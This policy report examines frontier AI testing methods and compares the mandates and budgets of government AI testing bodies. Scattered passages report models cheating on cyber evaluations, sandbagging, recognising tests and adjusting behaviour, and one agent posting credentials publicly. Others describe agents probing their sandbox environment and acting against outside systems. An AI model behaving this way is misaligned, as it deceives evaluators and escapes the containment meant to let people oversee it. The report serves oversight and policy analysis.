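Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark, but feedback mattered much more on some than on others. A test should therefore give the model the kind of feedback a person would get in practice. A hacker usually finds out at once whether a stolen password works, so a cyber test should provide that feedback. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may wait days for an ambiguous result, so a test that instantly marked each answer right or wrong might exaggerate the help a model gives.

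A larger budget doesn't always help. On the medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, and on a minority of tasks newer models did worse than older ones. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sensibly suggests reporting a single number when a score hardly changes with spending, and otherwise using a measure that takes spending into account. AISI plans to look for a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more computation no longer lets a model complete harder tasks.

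Tools can change a result as much as budget does. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 models in Booz Allen's test, scoring 13 against Mythos's 80. According to The Next Web, Booz Allen then gave Sonnet 5 a cheap additional piece of software, and the result undermined the company's own ranking. A regulator that had exempted Sonnet 5 because of its low rank would have missed the danger, which came from combining the model with a tool that an attacker could add later. According to techUK's summary of AISI's trends report, AISI also found that better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools, consistently raises cyber scores.

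Further training can also restore an ability that a developer has tried to remove. In October 2026 AISI tested open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked and was selective, but its effects didn't necessarily survive fine-tuning (training a finished model a little more on new data). If a model's weights are public, testers who don't fine-tune it will miss what a user with the right data could achieve.

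Mundane problems can make scores too low or too high. AISI warns that bugs in a test can stop a model from solving a task it could otherwise solve, and it now reads transcripts of the model's work as well as counting successes. Cheating can inflate scores, and in July 2026 AISI reported it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model found the answer in a file that the testers forgot to delete, for example, its score would overstate its hacking ability, although the cheating would itself be a finding.

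### What 50 failures leave open

Chance also limits what testers can conclude. If a model fails a task in all 50 independent runs, it may still be able to do it. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%, so testers can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is no higher than about 5.8%.

A success rate of 5.8% is dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. At that rate, the probability of failing 50 times in a row is about 5%, so the probability of failing 100 times in a row is 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.25%. An attacker who makes 100 attempts will succeed at least once about 99.7% of the time. The model's true rate could also be zero, because the experiment can't distinguish a rate of 5.8% from a rate of zero.

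| Runs without a success | Highest true rate at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Evaluators commonly run each task five times, as AISI did in its expert-level cyber tests and as McFadyen and colleagues did. When researchers combine results from many tasks, five runs of each are enough to show that larger budgets help, but AISI acknowledges that its samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely. Five failures on a single dangerous task are only weak evidence that a model can't do it.

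Successes are much more informative than failures. After 12 successes in 12 runs, the true rate could be as low as 78% at the same confidence, but no sensible decision about GPT-6.2 Astra depends on whether it defeats such a network 78% or 100% of the time. A body can often establish in an afternoon that an ability exists, but may need hundreds of runs to make a useful statement about one it hasn't found.

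The calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of success and that the result of one run doesn't affect another. Both assumptions can fail:

- A shared fault can spoil all the runs. If the testers forgot to install a debugger, 50 failures are closer to one failure repeated 50 times.
- Runs can influence each other. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one agent deliberately posted its login details in public so that other agents in the same test could use them.
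- Five runs on each of ten tasks are not 50 runs on one task. The model might have no chance on nine of them and a good chance on the tenth.
- Real attackers learn from their mistakes, so their hundredth attempt may be much better than their first.

Even when the assumptions hold, the 5.8% applies only to the testers' setup and does not account for an attacker with better tools. Statistical methods can reduce some of the other problems. AISI has published a method called HiBayES that models how results vary between tasks and AI models. It has also published a tool that keeps running tests where the estimates are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

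### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a firewall, a frontier model might behave differently because somebody is evaluating it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, says that recent models detect evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to weights and training logs doesn't solve the problem. The paper is political theory and relies on other researchers' experiments for this, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. If it is common, making developers hand over more information, the ordinary remedy for secrecy, will be less useful than lawmakers expect.

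Models can find out a lot about the environment they are running in. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what it could reach. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI had taken some steps to prevent this.

A model that recognises it is being tested can affect the results differently depending on the test. In a capability evaluation, it might sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability. In 2025 AISI tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, where investigators examine models without knowing which ones hide their abilities. In a test of behaviour, a model might follow the rules because it thinks someone is watching, so testers would overestimate how well it behaves elsewhere.

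A model can also be wrong about its surroundings. According to iTnews, a Mythos 5 agent in one of AISI's tests reasoned that GitHub, a website where programmers share code, was probably real, but apparently still concluded that the developers it dealt with there were part of the test. Testers therefore can't assume that a model that mentions a test has understood its situation, or that it would have behaved harmlessly if it had known the truth.

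More realistic tests should be harder for models to recognise as tests. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) quotes Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, arguing that testers may need to give some models controlled internet access to measure them under conditions close to a real attack. But that access also gives a model a way to reach people who never agreed to take part.

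### Where security and capability testing meet

Several parts of this work need security specialists. They built the range that GPT-6.2 Astra defeated, and only someone who knows how companies defend their networks can judge whether a simulated network is realistic. They can also tell whether a model has found a new attack route or repeated a published one.

Safeguard evaluations are the closest match to ordinary security testing because they have a defined system, a rule it should enforce and an attacker trying to get around that rule. OpenAI reports that on its own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this large improvement, Astra still let through 8.5% of the requests. If attempts were independent, a person who made 20 would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. But similar prompts tend to fail together, and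 OpenAI also monitors accounts, so the real figure could be quite different.

Looking for the worst case, as security testers do, is therefore more useful here than taking an average. AISI found universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request, in every system it tested, according to techUK's account of the institute's trends report. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces them even against the best-defended systems. A developer's system could score well against a fixed set of known jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to a new one.

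Security methods apply most directly to protecting the weights, since nobody needs to elicit anything to check who can copy a file.

The tests also need containment. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that when a model uses a tool, such as running a program, AISI carries out the action in a sandbox to isolate it from outside systems. Containment is a security problem in which the attacker is the model being tested, and that model may be better at hacking than most of the staff. The problem becomes harder when testers want realistic results. OpenAI describes one set of AISI tests in which the institute deliberately allowed internet access, and another at Irregular in which a misconfiguration allowed it. Models acted against outside systems in both sets of tests.

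AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in response to its own incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute then tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs its tests, with help from the NCSC. Most evaluations could resume around the start of October. A testing body without a security agency's help might have taken longer.

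### Where security expertise runs out

Biology is the clearest case. A cyber tester can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in, but nobody should test a model by letting it help make a real pathogen. Testers have to use safer substitutes and then judge how much these reveal. The human uplift studies that the AI Safety Institute proposed early on compare people using a model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. If novices with the model complete more steps of a harmless laboratory procedure, biologists still have to decide whether those steps are the ones that stop real attackers, and a network specialist would have little to contribute to that decision.

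Measuring how persuasive an AI system is requires experiments on people. AISI studied the persuasive power of conversational AI in large experiments published in *Science* in December 2025. No single event marks success in such a test, so researchers measure how far opinions move on average compared with a control group, and whether the effect lasts. They also need ethical approval and enough participants to detect small changes. Most security laboratories lack social scientists' experience with these requirements.

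Tests for misaligned behaviour measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. A model may be able to sabotage a research project but almost never do so, or do so only when its instructions conflict. The measured rate depends on which situations the testers invent. AISI has tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In separate tests, it examined how features of the environment affect whether models act against users' intentions. To explain an unwanted action, researchers need to understand both how developers train models and how the attack worked.

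All of these tests depend on statistics. Most hacking tasks have an obvious result, but many answers in medicine or biology require judgement. McFadyen and colleagues used another language model to mark two of their benchmarks, which is cheap but adds the marker's errors to the results. Someone has to check those marks against human experts' marks and decide how many runs are enough. In a joint exercise in 2025, AI Security Institute staff and their counterparts abroad focused more on methods than on scores, because earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could greatly change the results.

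A security agency can therefore supply some of a testing body's staff, and probably its whole containment team. It would need to recruit biologists, social scientists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers, or work with institutions that employ them.

### What a testing body needs

The body's capability testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, a high token limit, and permission to connect their own tools. They should also be able to fine-tune the model if the developer will release its weights or let customers fine-tune it. To check for cheating and sandbagging, they need full transcripts, including the model's reasoning where the developer can provide it.

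Testing safeguards requires the product itself, and the defence think tank RUSI (2026) notes that one model can support many products with different risks. AISI attributes its safeguard work with Anthropic and OpenAI partly to having access to non-public tools and safeguard details. Ordinary customer access would have made that work slower and less thorough.

Computation is affordable for many tests but expensive for a few. At its limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. At that average, running its full set of 71 cyber puzzles five times each would cost roughly $3,550. Running each puzzle 300 times, enough to lower the highest rate that could go undetected to about 1%, would cost $213,000. A body can avoid much of this cost by using many runs only for the few tasks whose results would change a decision.

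AISI estimates that work that takes a person a week can take a model billions of tokens, at least 20 times the limit in these tests. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. This usually falls as the budget grows, because more runs have time to finish, and rises again once the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. The budget where it is lowest is reasonable for judging what a profit-seeking criminal could afford. A hostile government might spend far more, so a body concerned with national security should test with larger budgets.

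Testers may be shorter of time than of money. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its safety report on the model on the 17th. Testers can run many attempts at once, but they can't shorten any one of them. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so four days would have allowed two consecutive rounds. If the first round had exposed a setup error, the testers would have had one chance to fix it and no time to follow up anything surprising. A law that gives testers a set number of days should allow enough time to repeat the longest test in full at least once.

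Building the tests takes even longer. Zero Energy took five months to build and may already be too easy for the next model, so a testing body has to start on new tests well before it knows which models it will receive. It may also need to examine models earlier, because AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says risks are now emerging during development, and an evaluation shortly before release would miss them.

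Testing each model once is not enough. The median cost of defeating Zero Energy fell by about 61% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and cheaper tokens will make some abilities affordable to more people. The regulator should therefore keep its access to each model after release and repeat its tests when elicitation methods improve, when the developer changes the safeguards, or when an incident suggests that the first result was wrong.

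The regulator's own facilities must be as secure as those it examines. In summer 2026 the AI Security Institute used frontier models to search a copy of its research platform for weaknesses and found a previously unknown flaw in its cloud environment that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The regulator has to guard against both spies and the models it tests, so it needs separate networks for its most dangerous tests, staff who watch those tests as they run, and someone with the authority to stop a run at once.

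## Mandates and powers of the bodies now at work

A body needs access to the models to make use of good testing methods. Of the five bodies now at work in Europe and the United States, only the AI Office can demand that access.

| | AISI | CAISSI | AI Office | INESIA | DE-AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government decision, no statute | Commerce Department directives, no statute | EU AI Act | Partnership of four public bodies | National Security Council decision |
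| Parent | Cabinet Office | Commerce Department, through NIST | European Commission | Prime minister's security secretariat and economy ministry | BSI and Federal Network Agency, for now |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand it | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model | None | None |
| Publication | Publishes many results | Stopped in 2026 | Confidentiality rules apply | Members publish separately | Plans to pass findings to business and civil society |
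| Independence | Ministers set its remit | Acting director, informal reporting to the White House | Part of the EU's executive | Members answer to their own ministries | Parent agencies hold enforcement powers |

### AISI and the model it didn't get

A willing company can give AISI more than a law would probably require. Between May and August 2025, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models stripped of their guardrails, internal guidance on safety policy, and access to the models it uses for safety monitoring, according to CyberScoop. AISI's testers tell the company what they find, and the company tries to fix it and reports back. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) describes a case in which the team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. According to NIST, OpenAI and Anthropic have also published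 accounts of security improvements they made after joint work by AISI and its US counterpart.

These are good results for an institute that has no power to compel anyone. They are also the cases that companies were happy to publicise, and outsiders would rarely hear about a weakness that a company chose not to fix. Wählisch (2026) points out in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that a company can cite government testing in its report on a model without disclosing what the testers found or whether they considered the fix adequate. An institute that criticises a company too forcefully may not get access to that company's next model.

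AISI can also lose access without having criticised anyone. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI, although it gave comparable US organisations access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as saying that this had never happened before with a major model. The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. In IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, ahead of its release.

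On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said that the developers are American and that the government wants to secure US systems before it lets partners see a new model. On 12 October, the Straits Times carried a report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), that the administration had reversed the request. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, so at least OpenAI was sharing models again.

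The American concern is serious. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, every extra organisation that holds it before someone fixes those flaws adds to the risk of a leak. But American and British testers could work at the same time under the same security rules. If they test in sequence, and a US review takes 30 days and the developer releases the model on day 31, AISI would have only one day to test it before launch.

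Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than CAISSI. A rule that puts American testers first could therefore leave the better-equipped institute with the least time to test, although classified testing by US security agencies might partly compensate. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

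Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that AISI "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law might not have helped in this case, because it would most naturally apply to models offered in Britain, and Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations. The worldwide inspection power that ministers have proposed would reach further, but a company headquartered in California would probably still follow an American request over a conflicting British order.

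### CAISSI's changing purpose

CAISI also works through voluntary agreements. The Trump administration kept them but changed the institution's purpose. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the name in June 2025, he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security" (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*).

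Under its current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in government. It is to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and look for back doors in foreign models. It is also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That last task conflicts with testing, because if the centre published evidence of a serious danger in an American model, European regulators could use it as grounds for restricting the model.

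The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation expanded its access to AI models in May 2026 by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These build on its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have been renegotiated. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the centre had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers supply versions with reduced guardrails. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the agreements also allow testing in classified environments and that any resulting improvements are voluntary. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reports that Meta had still not signed an agreement in late June, when the White House was pressing it to submit its models.

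The government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since, according to ABC News. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Officials at the centre were then asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials said.

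Critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons, or that someone could alter findings to suit the technology industry. The evidence for the new reporting line comes from anonymous sources, and the critics are describing what could happen. But a halt in publication makes their fear much harder to test, because outsiders can compare a centre's results with AISI's or a developer's, and ask about any difference, only if the centre publishes them.

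Others argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because the government had just given the most important decisions about frontier models to other agencies, as the next part explains, and a small division of the Commerce Department has little influence over those decisions. But this influence would depend on the president staying interested and on the centre not bringing too much bad news. A law that fixed the director's term and required publication would protect the centre better, and the centre could still brief the White House.

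### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of designing a review of frontier models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). They must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST, but the order doesn't mention the testing centre. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, a rejected draft from May left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultation.

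For a developer that chooses to take part, the review works like this:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model".
2. Agencies assess the model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the NSA decides whether it passes the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
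3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities.

The May draft would have allowed 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, the government's access could start on 30 January, two months before the public gets the model. A developer with no trusted partners would offer at most 30 days in total.

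The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so the order would not apply to a model that was bad at hacking but could help someone grow a pathogen. CAISSI's mandate includes biological and chemical risks, so the two arrangements partly complement each other, but a developer can decline both.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the order might miss a dangerous model: a major developer might not take part, the agencies might define "covered" too narrowly, or the review might be too short. It also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the roles of the organisations doing the technical work are unclear.

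The agencies finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, though the framework itself is not. Only companies in the process would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The article adds that it was not publicly known whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. AISI's access could depend on the answer. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). In September, organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

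Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, as it does for other capability tests. But the rules on who reviews a model, how long they have and how a developer can challenge the result could be published without helping anyone cheat. Publishing them would let Congress and other governments judge whether the process works.

### The power Washington used in June

Under the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. Another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The administration used one of these powers ten days after the order, and three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, to issue a directive restricting access to Anthropic's models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* attributes the directive to concerns about technologies essential to national security and to a disagreement over a jailbreak that adversaries might exploit. Forlini reports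 that the resulting export controls effectively took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market while the company and the government strengthened their security. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

So the United States can stop a frontier model, although neither CAISI nor the order provides the power to do it. This probably makes the review feel less voluntary. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google provided early access to a cybersecurity model later that month. Both companies may have wanted the government's help, but they had also just seen it act against a rival.

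Export controls are a poor substitute for a regulator's power to hold back a model. They are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they suit a model that adversaries might steal or misuse better than one that is dangerous to everyone, including Americans. The administration also did not publish a test that Fable 5 had failed, so other developers couldn't tell what they had to do to keep their own models on the market.

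The administration has otherwise kept to voluntary commitments. In late September six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. The title of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests that the agreement isn't legally binding. The government hasn't explained how it will check that the companies keep their promises, according to ABC News.

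### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office has legal authority that the other bodies lack. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and that its fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Office can fine a company solely for refusing a request for information. The rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

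The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and found the office very cooperative before August. The requests now assume that a provider has:

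- checked whether its model counts as general-purpose and whether it poses systemic risk
- drafted the documentation that the AI Act requires
- appointed a representative in the EU
- signed the EU's code of practice for such models or found another way to comply.

Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties under Article 55. The office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The channels could be as valuable as the requests, because they give the office sources that don't depend on what a developer chooses to disclose.

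Requests for information are the first step in the sequence of powers that Christoph described, and the easiest to carry out. A lawyer can see when a provider has failed to send a document, but if the provider reports that its model can't help an amateur make a pathogen, somebody has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to bring the ability out. The AI Act lets the office appoint independent experts for evaluations, but as Christoph noted, few people are qualified.

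The office's authority also depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and the office probably has no authority over such a model until the developer brings it to the EU. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, needed months of talks before it began testing the older Mythos 5 in September, and it did not have access to Mythos 5.1. The office could also demand access to a model that Washington has restricted. The developer would then have to disobey either the EU or the US, and an EU fine would not resolve that conflict.

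The office is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. A decision to pull an American model from the market could become part of a larger dispute, especially as CAISI's mandate includes resisting foreign regulation. But the AI Act gives the office written grounds for acting, so it is harder for a commissioner to quietly drop a strong case than for a minister to redirect an institute that has no statute.

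### INESIA: four bodies without a legal entity

France created INESIA by linking four existing bodies: ANSSI, the testing laboratory LNE, the computing research institute Inria, and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms for regulators. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security, which also oversees ANSSI, steers INESIA together with the economy ministry.

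INESIA's members bring a useful mix of skills. ANSSI knows how attackers work, has contacts among the operators of critical systems, and has supervised product-evaluation laboratories for decades. LNE has expertise in measurement and extensive experience evaluating AI systems. Inria has researchers who understand how models learn, and PEReN is used to examining companies' algorithms from the outside. Together they have many of the skills that a security agency lacks on its own, though none of the four is an obvious employer for biologists.

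INESIA has not inherited a right to test models. ANSSI's regulatory powers concern the security of organisations, products and services. They might let ANSSI ask how a French hospital protects a system that uses AI, but not make a developer hand over an unreleased model for capability testing.

Because INESIA isn't a legal entity, it also can't sign contracts or hire anyone in its own name. If a developer agreed to share a model with LNE in confidence, ANSSI's staff could see it only if the contract allowed them to. Each new model might then require terms that suit all four members, and testers rarely have time to negotiate those before a release. A single agreement covering all four members in advance would remove most of this problem without a new law.

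INESIA's structure offers some protection from political pressure, because a minister who disliked a result would have to persuade several institutions to suppress it. But its four member institutions have other work, and none of their heads would have to answer for a dangerous model that INESIA failed to test.

### DE-AISI and its parents' powers

Germany endorsed the idea of a national institute at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and its National Security Council decided to create one on 8 June 2026. Wählisch recalls that by then there was a public debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against the German financial system. A first core team was at work by early August, and the government formally announced the institute on 31 August, with Berlin as its location for the first phase. Pralle and colleagues describe it as a virtual institution that for now draws on its two parent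 agencies.

The BSI gives DE-AISI security specialists, secure facilities and a place in Germany's national security system. The Federal Network Agency, now the central authority for enforcing the AI Act within Germany, contributes close knowledge of the Act and experience of supervising large companies. Neither agency is an obvious source of experts on biological weapons or on models that escape their operators' control, although current proposals would have DE-AISI cover both.

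The government hasn't settled how wide the mandate should be. The council's decision seems to concern mainly cybersecurity, while the digital ministry has announced a second phase with more subjects and capacity. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants the institute to study only systemic threats from frontier models. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence would add privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment, healthcare and policing. Pralle and colleagues suggest including specialised models that can cause comparable harm, such as genome models that might help someone design a pathogen. A mandate limited to the EU's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk could miss such models.

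A vague mandate makes it harder to get access to unreleased models, because developers want to know whether they are dealing with scientists or with a future regulator. DE-AISI is to have no regulatory tasks, but both of its parent bodies enforce rules. Pralle and colleagues write that a developer could worry that the Federal Network Agency might use information volunteered to DE-AISI to ask the European Commission to act against the developer under the AI Act. They therefore suggest that DE-AISI share only general findings with its parent bodies, and nothing about a particular developer that a regulator could use.

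Wählisch wants nearly the opposite. He warns that DE-AISI's work could be excellent and still change nothing if no set procedure obliges anyone to act on its findings. He argues that Germany should decide in advance when the institute must involve the BSI, the Federal Network Agency or the AI Office, and who can demand a correction.

The two proposals conflict only over information that developers share in confidence. DE-AISI could also test models that anyone can buy or download, and pass those results to every regulator in full without breaching confidence. For unreleased models, it could follow the rule that would suit AISI, under which it would have to report defined dangers and keep everything else confidential. If the list of dangers were public, a developer would know before sharing a model what the institute would have to report.

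DE-AISI's permanent legal form is also undecided. Pralle and colleagues favour a limited company owned by the federal government, mostly because it could hire and spend more freely. This form would do less for independence, because the government, as the only shareholder, would appoint the director and could issue instructions. If the institute is to publish findings that embarrass a minister, the law that creates it will have to grant that right explicitly.

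The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* reports that Bitkom wants Germany to follow the British model "as closely as possible". AISI's scientific reputation makes it a sensible model, but the events of September show that reputation doesn't guarantee access to AI models. DE-AISI will ask the same American companies for access to those models, with no record of testing to offer in return. Until it has one, Germany will depend largely on what institutes abroad are willing to share.

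### Capacity without authority, and authority without capacity

AISI is the clearest example of a body that can test models but has no authority over developers. It found serious weaknesses, and companies fixed some of them because they wanted its help, but it had no recourse when a developer withheld a model. The AI Office has the authority and has started to use it, but its first requests produced documents, and it has not yet shown publicly that it can test a frontier model as well as AISI can. CAISI has little testing capacity or authority beyond its agreements, and the officials who took Fable 5 off the market acted under a law unrelated to CAISI's tests.

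Enforcement powers and the capacity to test models have both taken governments years to build. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began more than five years later. Britain took about three years to get from a small taskforce to an institute that could build a test like Zero Energy. A country should therefore start building both at the same time, even if they end up in separate bodies.

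Europe's national institutes could supply some of the AI Office's experts. This would be easier for France, whose security agency is already a regulator, than for Germany, which has promised developers that its institute will stay out of enforcement.

A lack of access is also easier to notice than a lack of expertise. When AISI didn't get access to Mythos 5.1, newspapers reported it within days and the government had to respond. If the AI Office accepted a developer's weak test because nobody on its staff could tell it was weak, the file would look complete, and the mistake might be discovered only after an incident.

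## Staff, pay and budgets

To recognise a weak test, a regulator must employ people who could have run a better one. Such people are scarce, and existing bodies differ widely in how many they employ.

| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | About 200, more than 100 of them technical (June 2026) | £66 million a year (by mid-2026), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| CAISSI | A very small division (November 2026) | $10 million a year (November 2026) |
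| AI Office's evaluation unit | 36 (July 2026) | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| DE-AISI | A first core team (August 2026) | Industry wants at least €100 million over two years, then €75 million a year (June 2026) |

AISI's headcount comes from *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's June 2026 advert for one of its two top jobs. A month earlier, The Star reported a figure of roughly 100, which probably covers only technical staff. The annual accounts of DSIT, the science department that then housed the institute, also list more than 100 technical staff (DSIT, 2026). Up to half of AISI's staff therefore work on policy, security, operations and other support, and a government planning a similar body should budget for these roles too.

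The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists funding of £66 million per financial year, or about £330,000 per employee. Salaries can account for only part of that. The institute also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, which a country copying the British model would have to build or rent.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the full package for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million. If AISI spends the £120 million over three years, its annual budget will grow by about 60%. According to ABC News, CAISSI, the American centre, has lost staff, and its $10 million budget is about an eighth of AISI's annual budget. At last May's exchange rate, £120 million would fund CAISSI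 at its current level for 16 years.

The unit in Brussels that evaluates models had 36 people when the AI Office's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). AISI, which has no enforcement work, has nearly three times that many technical staff.

The German figures are a request from Bitkom. *Germany’s AI security needs its own centre of excellence* (Euro Security, 2026) reports that Bitkom modelled them on the British example. The €75 million requested is close to AISI's £66 million. Most of the money would go to staff, research and secure infrastructure.

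The BSI, one of DE-AISI's parent agencies, employs well over a thousand people, many times more than any of these bodies. But its staff protect government networks, certify products and respond to attacks, so its size is a poor guide to how many people it could lend to a team that tests frontier models.

### Who has to be on the staff

A body that tests models and handles incident reports needs at least eight kinds of specialist. A security agency already employs about half of those kinds.

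| Role | Main work | Does a security agency have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineers | Elicit abilities, fine-tune models, connect tools | A few |
| Cyber specialists | Build test networks, judge whether an attack is realistic | Yes |
| Biology and chemistry specialists | Choose safe substitutes for dangerous tasks, interpret results | Rarely |
| Statisticians | Decide how many runs are enough, estimate uncertainty | A few |
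| Infrastructure and security staff | Run sandboxes, watch tests, protect models from theft | Yes |
| Incident analysts | Sort reports, find patterns, send warnings | Yes |
| Investigators | Work out what happened and why | Yes, for break-ins |
| Lawyers | Negotiate access, protect secrets, draft formal demands | Yes, though few know AI law |

Investigators from a security agency would start with some of the skills they need. When an AI agent breaks into a company's network, they can recover the commands it ran and the servers it reached. But explaining why it broke in takes someone who understands how the developer trained the model and can rerun it under slightly different instructions.

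Even the AI Security Institute is still looking for people who can do this well. Its *Expression of Interest* invites researchers with ideas for "agentic controls and forensics", meaning ways to restrain AI agents and reconstruct what they did. It concerns systems more than a year away and does not offer a definite job. A new body should therefore expect to train its own investigators, perhaps by pairing an intrusion specialist with a machine-learning engineer on each case.

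### What AISI pays

The same advert gives AISI's technical pay scale. Each salary combines ordinary civil service pay with a technical allowance.

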